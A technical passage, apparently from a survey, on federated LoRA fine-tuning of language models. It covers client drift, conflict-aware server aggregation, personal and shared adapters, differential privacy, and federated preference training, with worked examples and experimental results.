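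If each client instead trains until its own loss stops falling, the first always returns 1 and the second always returns −1. The server averages these to 0.5 in every round. The average loss there is 0.94, compared with a minimum of 0.75. Hu and colleagues describe unlimited local training as averaging the clients' separate optima, and say practical settings fall somewhere between that and minimising the average loss.

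Shorter rounds reduce drift but don't resolve disagreement between clients' objectives. In the original example, where both losses are equally steep, training leads to w = 0.5 whether clients take one local step per round or unlimited steps, and the second client is just as badly off in both cases.

### What LoRA adds to drift

With LoRA, the few directions along which each adapter changes the weights can also come to differ between clients. According to *CF-LoRA* (2026), the clients' A matrices remain very similar after training, while their B matrices diverge as the data become more uneven. Initialization may explain part of this, since clients usually start with the same random A and learn everything in B.

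It is less clear how much harm drifting directions do. Senarath, Asif and Muralitharan (2026), in *Subspace-Constrained Federated Learning with Low-Rank Adaptation*, measured how far the clients' directions overlapped, on a scale where 1 means identical. Ordinary federated averaging and the other baselines scored between 0.958 and 0.991. A penalty for straying from a shared set of directions raised the overlap to about 0.9999. It also gave the best accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, with RoBERTa-large reaching 45.4%. Since the overlap had little room to improve, the penalty may have helped simply by keeping clients closer to the shared model.

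Overlap this high depends on clients starting from the same A. If each client drew its own random A, two clients' sets of 16 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would be almost perpendicular. *ILoRA* (Zhou, 2025) identifies random initialisation as a source of instability and gives all clients a coherent orthonormal one.

Clients' optimiser states can also drift apart. Most LoRA projects train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient (the second moment). It divides each step by the square root of the second moment. Two clients with the same adapter but different running averages will take different steps even on the same example.

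Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, attribute LoRA's weakness on uneven data to two mismatches. First, the exact average of the clients' updates, whose rank can exceed r, may fall outside the region where each client's own model worked well. Second, the clients' AdamW states differ. The paper bounds how far a client can drift from a centrally trained reference model, and the bound grows with the size of this difference. Errors in the second moment matter most, because AdamW divides by it. The bound is too loose to predict actual drift, but it suggests that the second moment is the statistic most worth synchronising.

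FedGaLore replaces LoRA on the clients. Each client computes the full gradient of the chosen weight matrices, projects it onto r directions and updates the weights along them. Unlike LoRA, FedGaLore re-estimates these directions during early training and later switches to random ones. Clients upload their compressed weight change and second moment, which roughly doubles the upload size. The server averages the weight changes, extracts the part of the second moments that the clients have in common, and sends that part back as the next starting optimizer state.

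Peng and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with 50 clients, five per round, and compared an even split of the data with a skewed one. With skewed data, the average score over the four GLUE tasks in their main comparison fell from 80.1% to 74.6% for FedIT, which averages the factors separately. Averaging the changes exactly, as FLoRA does, gave no protection against the skew, and FLoRA's score fell further, from 87.7% to 80.0%. FFA-LoRA, which freezes A, fell from 88.0% to 81.8%. The drops were smaller for averaging full weights (88.1% to 85.5%) and for FedGaLore (88.2% to 86.9%).

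Synchronising the optimiser state accounted for much of FedGaLore's advantage. Without it, the method's accuracy on the skewed GLUE split was 84.4%. On clip-art images from DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles, skew lowered the unsynchronised version's score by 10.8 points and the full version's by 3.7.

The advantage was smaller on a larger model. With Llama-2-7B, four clients and GSM8K, skew lowered scores by about 3 points for both FedIT (31.3% to 28.2%) and FedGaLore (44.9% to 41.9%). FedGaLore scored higher there because it trained better in general.

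Skewed splits like these are also a mild form of disagreement. They change how often each kind of example appears at a client, but clients never label the same sentence differently, so a single sufficiently good model could satisfy all of them. That is impossible when clients want different answers to the same question.

### Removing conflict at the server

Several methods change how the server combines the updates but not how clients train locally. Most borrow from multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks whose gradients may conflict.

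PCGrad, introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), checks each pair of gradients. If their inner product is negative, it removes from each the part that points against the other:

g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂.

With g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 2), this changes g₁ to (2.4, 1.2), which is perpendicular to g₂, and changes g₂ to (0, 2). FedGH, introduced in *Tackling the Non-IID Issue in Heterogeneous Federated Learning by Gradient Harmonization* (Zhang, Sun and Chen, 2023), applies this projection to client updates at the server and then takes the usual weighted average. With weights of ¾ and ¼, the average is (1.8, 1.4), which lowers both losses.

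Pairwise projection is less reliable with more clients, because removing a conflict with the third client can bring back a conflict with the second. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad works well only if it processes the gradients in random order, and suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may therefore not always be right.

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for one direction that helps every client by taking the shortest weighted average, d, of the clients' gradients. In the example, the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and d is (0.6, 1.2), whose inner product with each gradient is 1.8. The inner product of d with any client's gradient is never negative, because it is at least as large as the inner product of d with itself. If it were smaller for some gradient, shifting weight towards that gradient would give a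 shorter average.

MGDA stalls the other clients when one client has almost fitted its data, because that client's gradient is close to zero and so is the shortest weighted average of the gradients. FedMGDA+, the federated version by Hu and colleagues, first scales every update to the same length. It also keeps each client's weight within ε of its usual value, so ε = 0 gives ordinary averaging and ε = 1 gives unrestricted MGDA.

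Hu and colleagues tested FedMGDA+ on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and counted the clients whose training loss did not rise in a given round. FedMGDA+ had more such clients than the other methods. Their share approached 100% only when clients trained on all their data at once and the step size shrank over time. With batches of ten images, the updates were too noisy to keep every client's loss from rising.

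*Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Quinton and Rey, 2024) introduces UPGrad, which is designed to keep the guarantee for any number of objectives. UPGrad replaces each gradient with the nearest point in the dual cone, the set of all directions that have a non-negative inner product with every gradient. It then averages the results, and the average also lies in the cone. A client with a tiny gradient contributes little but does not stall the others. For two clients, UPGrad and FedGH give the same direction if they use the same weights.

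| Rule, with weights ¾ and ¼ | Combined direction d | g₁·d | g₂·d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | (2, 0.5) | 6 | −1 |
| FedGH and UPGrad | (1.8, 1.4) | 5.4 | 1 |
| MGDA | (0.6, 1.2) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Newer methods try to change a reference update as little as possible. *FedPCD* (2026) shifts the ordinary average only far enough to guarantee each client some minimum progress. For each layer, CRAFT finds the direction closest to the previous round's that agrees with every participating client. *Conflict-Aware Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models made of several specialised sub-networks. The server compares each client's update with a weighted consensus and projects the updates that oppose it.

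None of these rules can resolve a direct conflict between clients. In the one-parameter example, the gradients are exactly opposed at w = 0, so PCGrad, MGDA and UPGrad all return a step of zero and leave the model unchanged for every client. Clients in that position need personal adapters, or a model whose input specifies whose preferences to follow.

Published gains in accuracy are modest and uneven. With 20 clients and strongly skewed data, FedGH raised the accuracy of federated averaging from 41.0% to 43.9% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it gained two points with 20 clients but scored slightly below plain averaging with 5 and 30 clients. Zhang, Sun and Chen used one fixed random seed for these comparisons, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

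Such gains could also have two other explanations. Projection lengthens the combined update, which acts like a higher learning rate. It also changes how much each client counts. In the example, (1.8, 1.4) equals 0.83g₁ + 0.70g₂, so the second client's share of the weight rises from 25% to 46%.

### A test that changed only the direction

Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues separated these explanations in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (November 2026) by replacing the weighted average with UPGrad and keeping everything else the same, including the client weights. UPGrad's update was up to three times as long as the ordinary average, so they rescaled it to the same length. Any remaining difference in accuracy had to come from the update's direction.

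The experiments used three setups. In the first, 20 clients held CIFAR-10 images with moderately skewed labels and unequal amounts of data. In the second, five clients each held two of the ten classes, with no overlap, to maximize conflict. In the third, 20 clients fine-tuned a pretrained image model on Oxford-IIIT Pet, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. Clients made one pass through their data per round.

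The study measured four quantities that the usual argument for these methods treats as one:

- Conflict is how strongly the clients' updates oppose one another.
- Feasibility is whether the weighted average already agrees with every client's update, in which case it needs no repair.
- Faithfulness is how closely the update a client sends matches the true gradient of its loss.
- Displacement is how far UPGrad turns the average, once the change in length is removed.

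| | Skewed CIFAR-10 | Two classes per client | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pairs in conflict in a typical round | 57% | 99% | 37% |
| Rounds in which the average opposed some client | 83% | 6% | 0% |
| Cosine between update and true gradient, last round | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Mean angle by which UPGrad turned the average | 16.5° | 9.1° | 6.4° |
| Change in accuracy, in points | +0.78 | −0.23 | +0.52 |

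UPGrad improved accuracy on skewed CIFAR-10 from 56.7% to 57.5% and was ahead in 14 of 15 runs with different random seeds. It produced no detectable gain on the split with the most conflict. On Pets, UPGrad gained half a percentage point even though the average never conflicted with any client, so the gain cannot have come from correcting conflicts between the average and a client.

The gain on Pets was also fragile. The training code went through the data in the same order on every pass and dropped the last incomplete batch, so it never used about a fifth of the training images. When Gwardys and colleagues trained on all the images, plain averaging's accuracy rose by about six points and UPGrad's lead shrank to 0.07 points.

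Feasibility depended on earlier training. The 83% figure for skewed CIFAR-10 comes from models trained with UPGrad. In the runs with plain averaging, the average opposed some client in only 7% of rounds. Most of the harm that UPGrad repaired arose only because of its own earlier updates.

On skewed CIFAR-10, the cosine between a client's update and its true gradient fell from 0.85 in the first round to 0.28 in the last, because an update sums many local steps. UPGrad guarantees a direction that agrees with the clients' updates, but Gwardys and colleagues found that this direction opposed at least one client's true gradient in 44 of 90 cases. Even so, in the rounds they probed, UPGrad's step raised the loss of 2.4 of the 20 clients on average, while the plain average would have raised it for 7.9.

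In an exploratory test on the two-class split, clients took a single step on all their data so that their updates would match the gradients. UPGrad then did about eight points worse than plain averaging. The size of that gap is uncertain because the test used three seeds and a step size picked after one trial run, but the test gave no sign that a valid guarantee leads to a better model.

In one setup, UPGrad's gain rose from 0.06 points to about 0.9 as the CIFAR-10 split went from nearly even to strongly skewed. But client sizes also became more unequal, and in the most skewed split the largest client held about 40 times as much data as the smallest. The sweep therefore cannot separate the effect of conflict from the effect of client size.

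Two control experiments addressed this, using ten seeds. The first gave every client equal weight and ignored conflict. On skewed CIFAR-10 it gained 0.96 points over federated averaging, compared with 0.92 for UPGrad on the same seeds. On Pets, under the original procedure, it gained 1.37 points and UPGrad gained 0.52. The second control turned the average by the angle UPGrad would have used, but in a random direction. It gained 0.17 points on CIFAR-10 and lost 0.01 on Pets, neither distinguishable from zero.

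So UPGrad's direction was better than a random one, but no better than equal weighting, which gives small clients more weight than federated averaging does. On skewed CIFAR-10, the smaller half of the clients held 34% of the weight under federated averaging and 47% under UPGrad. A gain in accuracy alone is therefore not evidence that removing conflict helped. The equal-weighting result does not prove that UPGrad works by reweighting, though, since two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

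UPGrad's gain also nearly disappeared, falling to 0.04 points, when only ten of the 20 clients took part in each round. The average then opposed at least one client's update in 17% of rounds instead of 84%. Gwardys and colleagues could not explain why. Large federations of phones rarely have every client present, so many of them would not see the benefit.

UPGrad did not reliably make outcomes fairer either. The worst-off client's accuracy on skewed CIFAR-10 rose by 1.64 points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for the study's 21 comparisons.

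The study used small vision networks. The CIFAR-10 model had 62,000 parameters, and the Pets model trained 8.4 million of its 11.2 million. It did not use LoRA or language models, and did not test tuned versions of FedGH or FedMGDA+.

### Evidence from LoRA

Objectives may conflict more in LoRA than in full fine-tuning because they must share a few directions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this without federation in *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection*. They trained one RoBERTa-base adapter jointly on three GLUE tasks and applied PCGrad's projection separately to the gradients of the LoRA matrices A and B.

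At rank 8, separate adapters for each task averaged 89.9%, a shared adapter 88.4%, and a shared adapter with projection 89.6%. Projection therefore recovered 80% of the loss from sharing. The paper's abstract gives 95%, but its results table does not support that figure. Projection added 1.3 points at rank 4 and 0.7 at rank 32, which fits the idea that conflict matters more when the adapter has less capacity. Raising the rank from 4 to 32 without projection added 1.4 points, about as much as adding projection at rank 4.

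This result does not carry over directly to federated training. The trainer had a fresh gradient for every task at every step, so its updates were more faithful than what a client uploads after a full pass through its data. The trainer also weighted the tasks equally from the start, which rules out the main alternative explanation that Gwardys and colleagues found.

In federated LoRA, two clients can make the same change with factors that differ only in sign, as in the second worked example of the previous section. A server that checks the factors for conflict would then wrongly find a strong one. Comparing the products BA avoids this.

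Nobody appears to have run the equal-weight control on federated LoRA adapters, though it would change only one line of the averaging step. It also needs only the sum of the clients' updates, which secure aggregation can provide, whereas the projection methods need to compare individual updates.

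## Giving clients or groups their own adapters

When two clients' losses are minimized at different values of a shared parameter, no averaging rule can minimize both, but adding a private parameter for each client solves the problem. In the one-parameter example of the previous section, suppose client i uses w + vᵢ, where the server averages w and vᵢ stays on the client. With w = 0, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −1, both losses are zero. But the clients have learned nothing from each other and could have trained alone. Splitting the model improves on separate training only when part of what the clients need to learn is the same.

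A personal adapter is an adapter, or part of one, that stays with one client. The idea is older than federated LoRA. *Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* (2022) considered a private first layer, a private last layer, and a fully shared model to which each client adds its own small modules. With LoRA, all clients already share the base model, so the choice is which of the small trainable matrices to share.

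### Sharing A and keeping B

*Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduces FedSA-LoRA, in which each client trains both factors but uploads only A, halving the traffic. The server averages the A matrices into Ā, and client i continues training with W + BᵢĀ. Every client's adapter then responds to the same r combinations of the input, but each client's own B determines how they affect the output. If one clinic answers dosage questions and another refers patients who ask them to a doctor, the shared A could detect such questions while each clinic's private B steers the model toward that clinic's kind of reply.

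Guo and colleagues argue that A learns general knowledge and B learns what is specific to a client. They start from a single linear layer. Suppose a client needs the change Δ, and let S be the average of xxᵀ over its inputs x. If A is fixed, the B with the smallest squared error is

B = ΔSAᵀ(ASAᵀ)⁻¹,

which depends on the client's inputs through S. If B is fixed, the best A is (BᵀB)⁻¹BᵀΔ, and S drops out. (Guo and colleagues write B⁻¹Δ, but B is not square and has no ordinary inverse.)

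This derivation varies the clients' inputs but gives them all the same Δ. Clients with different objectives need different changes, so both the best A and the best B differ between them. Also, if the fixed A can express the needed change exactly, so that Δ = CA for some matrix C, the formula gives B = C, which does not depend on S.

Guo and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large separately at three clients and, as in *CF-LoRA*, found that the A matrices were similar while the B matrices diverged. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, tested whether the A matrices are similar because the clients start from the same A. They trained Llama-2-7B on classification and on summarisation, starting A from the same or different random values, and compared the directions the matrices span.

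The A matrices were very similar, even across tasks, when they started from the same initialization, but had little in common when they started from different ones, even on the same task. The B matrices were relatively similar in both cases. Ban and Ji also found that A stayed close to its initialization during training, while B accounted for nearly all the change in direction. They saw the same pattern with two federated clients and with Qwen2-7B.

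The measurements show that most of the adaptation happens in B, but the similarity of the A matrices is not evidence that they hold shared knowledge. If A barely changes, clients that share only A learn little from one another.

On GLUE tasks split unevenly among three clients, FedSA-LoRA nevertheless averaged 90.43%, compared with 89.33% for factor averaging and 89.39% for freezing A. On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence implies another, it reached a fixed target in 91 rounds, while factor averaging needed 167. Each round also carried half the traffic, so its total traffic was about 27% of factor averaging's. On GSM8K with Llama-3-8B, it beat factor averaging by 0.4 points, or about five of the 1,319 test questions.

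Guo and colleagues report that the advantage of private B matrices grows with skew. On QNLI, which asks whether a passage answers a question, it rose from 0.03 points to 1.40. Their text gives 1.84, but the scores in their table support the lower figure. The advantage rose from 1.05 to 1.40 on MNLI but shrank from 0.80 to 0.66 on SST-2, a sentiment task. These are single runs, so this is weak evidence that private B matrices help most when clients differ most.

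### Sharing B and keeping A

Ban and Ji drew the opposite conclusion from the asymmetry, that if B holds most of what a client learns, clients should share B. They first tested this without federation by training one model on several tasks with one shared B and several A matrices. Sharing A instead left A's gradient near zero and produced more conflicts between gradients.

The federated version, Fed-ALoRA, trains both factors at each client and averages only B. Ban and Ji tested it with eight clients, each holding one language task with 300 training examples. The tasks included resolving pronouns, judging grammar and turning structured records into text. Clients trained rank-8 adapters for ten rounds, making ten passes through their data in each round.

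The score is ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 100. To judge balance, Ban and Ji computed each client's percentage change from a model it trained alone, then averaged the changes over the eight clients. Positive numbers in the table are improvements.

| Method | Llama-2-7B: score | Llama-2-7B: mean change | Qwen2-7B: score | Qwen2-7B: mean change | Numbers sent per client per round (Llama / Qwen) |
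|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 79.67 | – | 82.75 | – | – |
| FedIT (share both factors) | 82.47 | +3.92% | 82.80 | +0.05% | 8.39M / 6.42M |
| FedSA-LoRA (share A) | 81.15 | +2.21% | 83.69 | +1.15% | 4.19M / 3.21M |
| Fed-ALoRA (share B) | 82.51 | +4.29% | 84.30 | +2.05% | 4.19M / 3.21M |

Fed-ALoRA beat FedSA-LoRA on both models with the same amount of traffic. Its lead over FedIT on Llama-2-7B was only 0.04 points, so its clear advantage there was halving the traffic. The eight clients had different tasks but did not need different answers to the same question, which helps explain why a fully shared adapter did so well.

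The mean change is also a poor measure of balance, because large gains for some clients can hide losses for others. With Fed-ALoRA on Llama-2-7B, the score of the client with the word-meaning task rose from 60.5 to 71.5, while that of the client judging grammar fell from 79.0 to 73.5. The grammar client would have done better training alone.

Ban and Ji also tested how much clients learned from one another by running each client's finished Llama-2-7B model on all eight tasks, seven of which that client had never trained on. The models averaged 44.30 when clients shared A and 66.32 when they shared B. This is the strongest evidence against sharing only A. The case for sharing A is better when clients have the same task with skewed labels, as in the GLUE experiments, but Guo and colleagues did not test sharing B there.

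Fed-ALoRA also has a version for clients with different ranks, which splits B into two smaller matrices that the server multiplies before averaging. With ranks from 8 to 64 on Llama-2-7B, it scored 82.50 and sent a quarter as much data as zero-padding, which scored 82.29. Sharing A the same way scored 79.17, below the 81.73 that clients reached by training alone.

### A shared adapter and a private one side by side

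Each client can also hold two complete adapters, one shared and one private, so that its model uses the weights W + BA + B′A′. *Dual-Personalizing Adapter for Federated Foundation Models* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2024) introduces FedDPA, in which clients upload only the shared BA. One variant finishes federated training, then copies the shared adapter into the private one and fine-tunes the copy on local data. Another trains the private adapter in every round, with the shared one frozen during that step.

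FedDPA includes the second adapter because a client's needs can change. Someone who normally uses the model for emails in English may need a translation into Chinese, a task the private adapter was not trained on but another client may have data for. FedDPA therefore sets the balance between the two adapters for each input.

In other teams' tests, it gained little over factor averaging. In Guo and colleagues' GLUE comparison, it averaged 0.14 points higher. In the eight-task comparison, it scored 0.5 points lower on Llama-2-7B and 0.4 higher on Qwen2-7B. Neither comparison included the unfamiliar tasks it was designed for. Ban and Ji list its traffic as twice FedIT's, although a client sends only one of its two adapters.

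Another difficulty with training both adapters at once is that the loss does not determine which adapter should learn what. Adding some change D to the shared adapter and subtracting D from every private adapter leaves every client's model the same. *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025) addresses this with a penalty that pushes the two adapters to be orthogonal, either in their weights or in the features they produce.

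*SDFLoRA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also trains a shared and a private adapter together. The server stacks the clients' shared adapters, as FLoRA does, then compresses the result to a fixed rank with an SVD. In tests with Llama-7B, eight clients and ranks from 4 to 16, SDFLoRA averaged 79.5% over seven test sets, compared with 77.8% for FLoRA and 75.9% for padding. When all clients used the same rank, it beat factor averaging by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

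Some of the scores are hard to explain. SDFLoRA reached 99.7% on RTE but only 72.2% on MNLI, though both test much the same skill. Plain factor averaging scored 88.7% on MNLI in tests by Guo and colleagues, which used a far smaller model. Some of the gains may therefore come from unusual training or evaluation settings.

### Adding noise only to the shared adapter

SDFLoRA adds differential privacy noise only to the shared adapter. At each step the client caps the length of every example's gradient for that adapter and adds random noise, while the private adapter learns from exact gradients. At a privacy budget of ε = 1, accuracy fell by 0.3 to 7.6 points across four test sets and four ranks, with an average drop of 3.2 points.

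Shen and colleagues do not state δ, the small allowance for failure that normally accompanies ε, or how they added up the privacy loss over many steps. The experiment also does not separate the benefit of not adding noise to the private adapter from the benefits of SDFLoRA's aggregation rule.

The design's privacy guarantee also has a gap. The usual calculation assumes that an example's gradient depends only on that example and on parameters that already contain noise. Here it also depends on the private adapter, which the client trained on all its records without noise. Removing one record changes the private adapter, and through it the gradients of every other record, so the upload can change by more than the noise can hide. Capping the size of the client's whole update and adding noise to it would avoid this, because the cap limits the update whatever the private adapter contains.

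### Several adapters chosen for each input

A single client may itself hold several kinds of data. A hospital might want help with discharge letters, billing codes and patient questions, and one private adapter would have to serve them all. *FedWeave*, which Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) published in July, groups examples instead of clients:

1. Each client converts its examples to vectors with the base model and sorts them into buckets of similar examples.
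2. It briefly trains a small adapter on each bucket and sends the resulting B matrices to the server.
3. The server groups buckets whose B matrices are similar and creates one *expert* adapter for each group.
4. In every round, clients train the experts together with a *router*, a small network that weighs the experts for each input. They upload changes to the experts that match their buckets, along with one router update.
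5. When the finished model answers, it uses only the expert with the highest weight.

FedWeave does not use task labels. Duan and colleagues tested it with 20 clients whose data mixed four tasks: text editing, school maths, tweet sentiment and science questions. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average score was 0.587 for FedWeave, 0.567 for FedIT and 0.565 for FedLEASE, which gives each group of similar clients its own expert and router. On Gemma-2-2B, FedWeave scored 0.516 and FedIT 0.484. Using one expert per answer instead of blending all four lowered the score by about 0.001 and cut response time by a third.

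Grouping examples was not enough by itself. When each bucket trained its own copy of the router and the server averaged the copies, the score on Llama fell to 0.558, below FedIT's. A router must be trained on different kinds of examples in one run to learn to tell them apart.

The grouping also has to be accurate. The four tasks are easy to distinguish, and the default method grouped 95% of buckets with others from the same task. When Duan and colleagues used a different clustering method on the clients, that figure fell to 25% and the score fell to 0.568, about the same as FedIT's.

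All FedWeave clients share the same experts and router. The router chooses an expert based only on the input, so two clinics that ask the same dosage question get the same expert and the same kind of answer. FedWeave can separate different tasks, but it can't resolve disagreements between clients about the same task.

### How a new client starts

The starting points in the table follow from the design of each method.

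| Method | The client trains | It uploads | A newcomer starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedSA-LoRA | A and B | A | The shared A and a B of zeros |
| Fed-ALoRA | A and B | B | The shared B and an A of its own |
| FedDPA | A shared and a private adapter | The shared adapter | The shared adapter, which it can copy as its private one |
| SDFLoRA | A shared and a private adapter | The shared adapter | The shared adapter and an untrained private one |
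| FedWeave | Experts and a router | Its matching experts' changes and the router's | All the experts and the router |

In FedSA-LoRA, the newcomer starts with just the base model and gets no benefit from the other clients until it has trained a B on its own data. In Fed-ALoRA, combining a new random A with the learned B would change the model arbitrarily. Starting from the same random A as the other clients should work better, since their A matrices barely changed during training. Setting A to zero would also be safe, and A could still learn because the shared B is not zero.

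A new client in FedDPA or FedWeave can use what other clients have learned without training first. But FedWeave fixes its groups before the first round, so a client that joins later with a new kind of data would have no matching expert.

*Amortizing Federated Adaptation* instead trains a shared network to generate an adapter for each client, so personalisation and aggregation become part of the same learning problem.

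### What clients give up

Private parameters learn from only one client's data. At rank 16, a private B for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 65,536 numbers, and a clinic with a few hundred notes would have to estimate them all from those notes. Yang, Long and colleagues describe the trade-off between personalising and sharing as more sensitive for small groups of new users with limited data in *Bi-level Personalization for Federated Foundation Models*.

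A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each of M clients wants to estimate one number from n examples, with noise of variance σ² in each example. A client that works alone has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The average over all clients has less noise, σ²/(Mn), but it misses this client's true value by some distance δ. Working alone is better only if

δ² > (σ²/n)(1 − 1/M).

With ten clients and σ = 1, a client with 100 examples should work alone only if δ exceeds about 0.095, compared with about 0.0095 for a client with 10,000 examples. The client with the least data therefore needs the most unusual objective to justify a private adapter, although the shared model may also serve that client worst.

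Private adapters also need storage and upkeep. In the GLUE tests, each FedDPA client trained 2.62 million parameters, compared with 1.83 million for factor averaging. If a phone rarely takes part, its private B was trained alongside an old A. Even so, FedSA-LoRA beat factor averaging by 0.3 to 1.2 points on three tasks in a test with 100 clients, 30% of which took part in each round.

There is also no single model to audit. Twenty hospitals using FedSA-LoRA end up with twenty models, each with a B matrix that the server has never received. The shared A matrix has no effect without a B, so testing it alone would not show how any hospital's model behaves. Duan and colleagues averaged the clients' B matrices to get one FedSA-LoRA model for their benchmark. It scored 0.556 on Llama-3.2-3B, below FedIT, but that score is for the averaged model, not the personal ones. FedWeave is easier to audit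 because all clients share its experts and router.

Keeping part of an adapter local does not protect the part a client sends. For one input vector x, the gradient with respect to A is (Bᵀg)xᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output, so every row is a multiple of x. If a client trains with plain gradient steps and uploads only A, the change in each row is a weighted sum of the client's layer inputs. FedWeave's grouping step may expose more, because the server receives a separate B matrix for each narrow bucket of a client's data, and the grouping reveals which clients hold similar material. Duan and colleagues list differential privacy and secure aggregation for these uploads as future work.

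## Training on clients' differing preferences

Most of the experiments so far used tasks with a correct answer, such as sentence classification or school maths. Preference training has no single correct answer, because one clinic may reasonably prefer direct replies and another cautious ones.

### How preferences train a language model

The training data are usually comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer somebody preferred. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses them to train a reward model, which scores answers. RLHF then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, normally the language model before this training.

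Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. If π(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the same probability under the reference model, DPO computes

h = β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]

for the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. The loss is −log σ(h), where σ(h) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). Training therefore raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how strongly the reference model holds the new one back.

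Both approaches have federated versions. In the algorithm from *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), each client takes several DPO steps on its own comparisons, and the server applies ordinary federated averaging. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024), clients train only a small selector, which picks the better of two answers, and the server averages the selectors. The combined selector then labels new comparisons, which can be used to tune the language model without any client's data.

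*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) distinguishes conflict between clients from conflict within one client. The two clinics above conflict with each other. A clinic that wants both thorough and short answers has competing objectives even if it trains alone.

### When clients prefer opposite answers

Suppose two clients compare the same two answers, X and Y. The first client holds three quarters of the data and prefers X, and the second prefers Y. If h measures the model's preference for X, the weighted average loss is

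−¾ log σ(h) − ¼ log σ(−h).

The loss is lowest at σ(h) = ¾, or h = log 3. This value of σ(h) matches the three-to-one split in preferences, but the model's answers need not. By the definition of h, the odds of X against Y rise by a factor of e^(h/β) = 3^(1/β), which is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 at the common setting β = 0.1. If training reaches this minimum, a three-to-one majority produces a model that almost never gives the minority's answer.

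With equal amounts of data, the two gradients cancel at h = 0 and the model does not move. The formula shows that this happens even when the clients use the same reference model, because their preferences are opposed. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, give an example of this kind but attribute the stall to reference drift, meaning that the clients have come to use different reference models, and say that a common reference would prevent it. Clients that share a frozen base model can avoid reference drift by using that model as the reference.

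The cancellation can be useful if clients then adapt the shared model locally. In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for 40 simulated clients in four equal groups. For example, one group preferred elementary, humorous answers, and another preferred PhD-level answers without jokes. They used Qwen2-0.5B as the base model, with rank-8 adapters.

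The federated average picked the preferred answer 50.4% of the time, which is about chance. After ten training steps on each client's own data, accuracy was 93.5%. Separate models trained centrally for each true group fell from 92.2% to 91.5%. Kim and colleagues explain that every client must learn to recognise the style of an answer, so averaging reinforces this shared skill. Clients differ in which style they prefer, so averaging cancels out those preferences, and each client can then quickly learn its own.

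The effect weakened when the groups had 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients. After 200 rounds, the averaged model had moved so far towards the majority that ten local steps of adaptation left its accuracy unchanged at 61.8%. Drawing clients evenly from the groups in each round raised accuracy after adaptation to 92.4%. FedGD, the method built on this result, first estimates the groups by having each client choose the best-fitting of several trial models. Longer training also helped, as plain averaging reached 90.6% after 400 rounds with the same unequal groups.

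The methods differed less on real preferences than on simulated ones. On summaries that 34 human annotators judged, FedGD reached 64.4% after local training and plain averaging reached 63.0%, a gap of about 24 answers out of 1,700. FedBiscuit, which keeps a separate model for each group of clients, reached 57.1%. The shared model scored about 61% before any adaptation, so these annotators agreed with one another far more than the simulated clients did.

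Clients with opposite preferences can also be given private adapters. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) gives each client a private adapter but averages the full base model, which gives up LoRA's reduction in network traffic. In a test on DistilGPT-2, a very small model, with five clients and 120 comparisons each, accuracy was about the same with and without the private adapters. Accuracy was measured on the clients' training comparisons, so the result is little evidence of how the method performs on new questions.

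### Clients that weigh the same goals differently

Clients may also care about the same objectives in different proportions, which a preference vector can express as one weight per objective. *FedPref* (Hartmann, Danoy and Bouvry, 2025) proposed a general method for this case. Each client trains on its own weighted sum of the objectives and never tells the server the weights.

For each layer, the server keeps only the largest changes in each client's update and measures the angle between every pair of clients' trimmed updates. Each client then receives its own average, weighted toward clients whose updates are similar to its own. When a group's average model stops changing, the server splits the group in two.

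Hartmann and colleagues tested FedPref on five reinforcement learning environments, including a submarine treasure hunt and a lunar lander. They used 20 clients (ten in the most demanding environment) and no language models. In the lunar lander environment with widely spread preferences, FedPref's clients earned an average reward of 29.5, compared with 18.5 for clients training alone. In a mining-cart environment with the same spread, no federated method beat training alone. Because the models were small, these results provide little evidence about whether the angles between LoRA updates would identify clients with similar preferences.

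### Trade-offs within each client

Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM*, deal with competing objectives inside each client. At every local step, a client generates answers to a batch of its prompts and scores them with one reward model per objective. It computes a gradient for each objective with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and then chooses non-negative weights λ₁ to λ_M, adding up to one, that minimise

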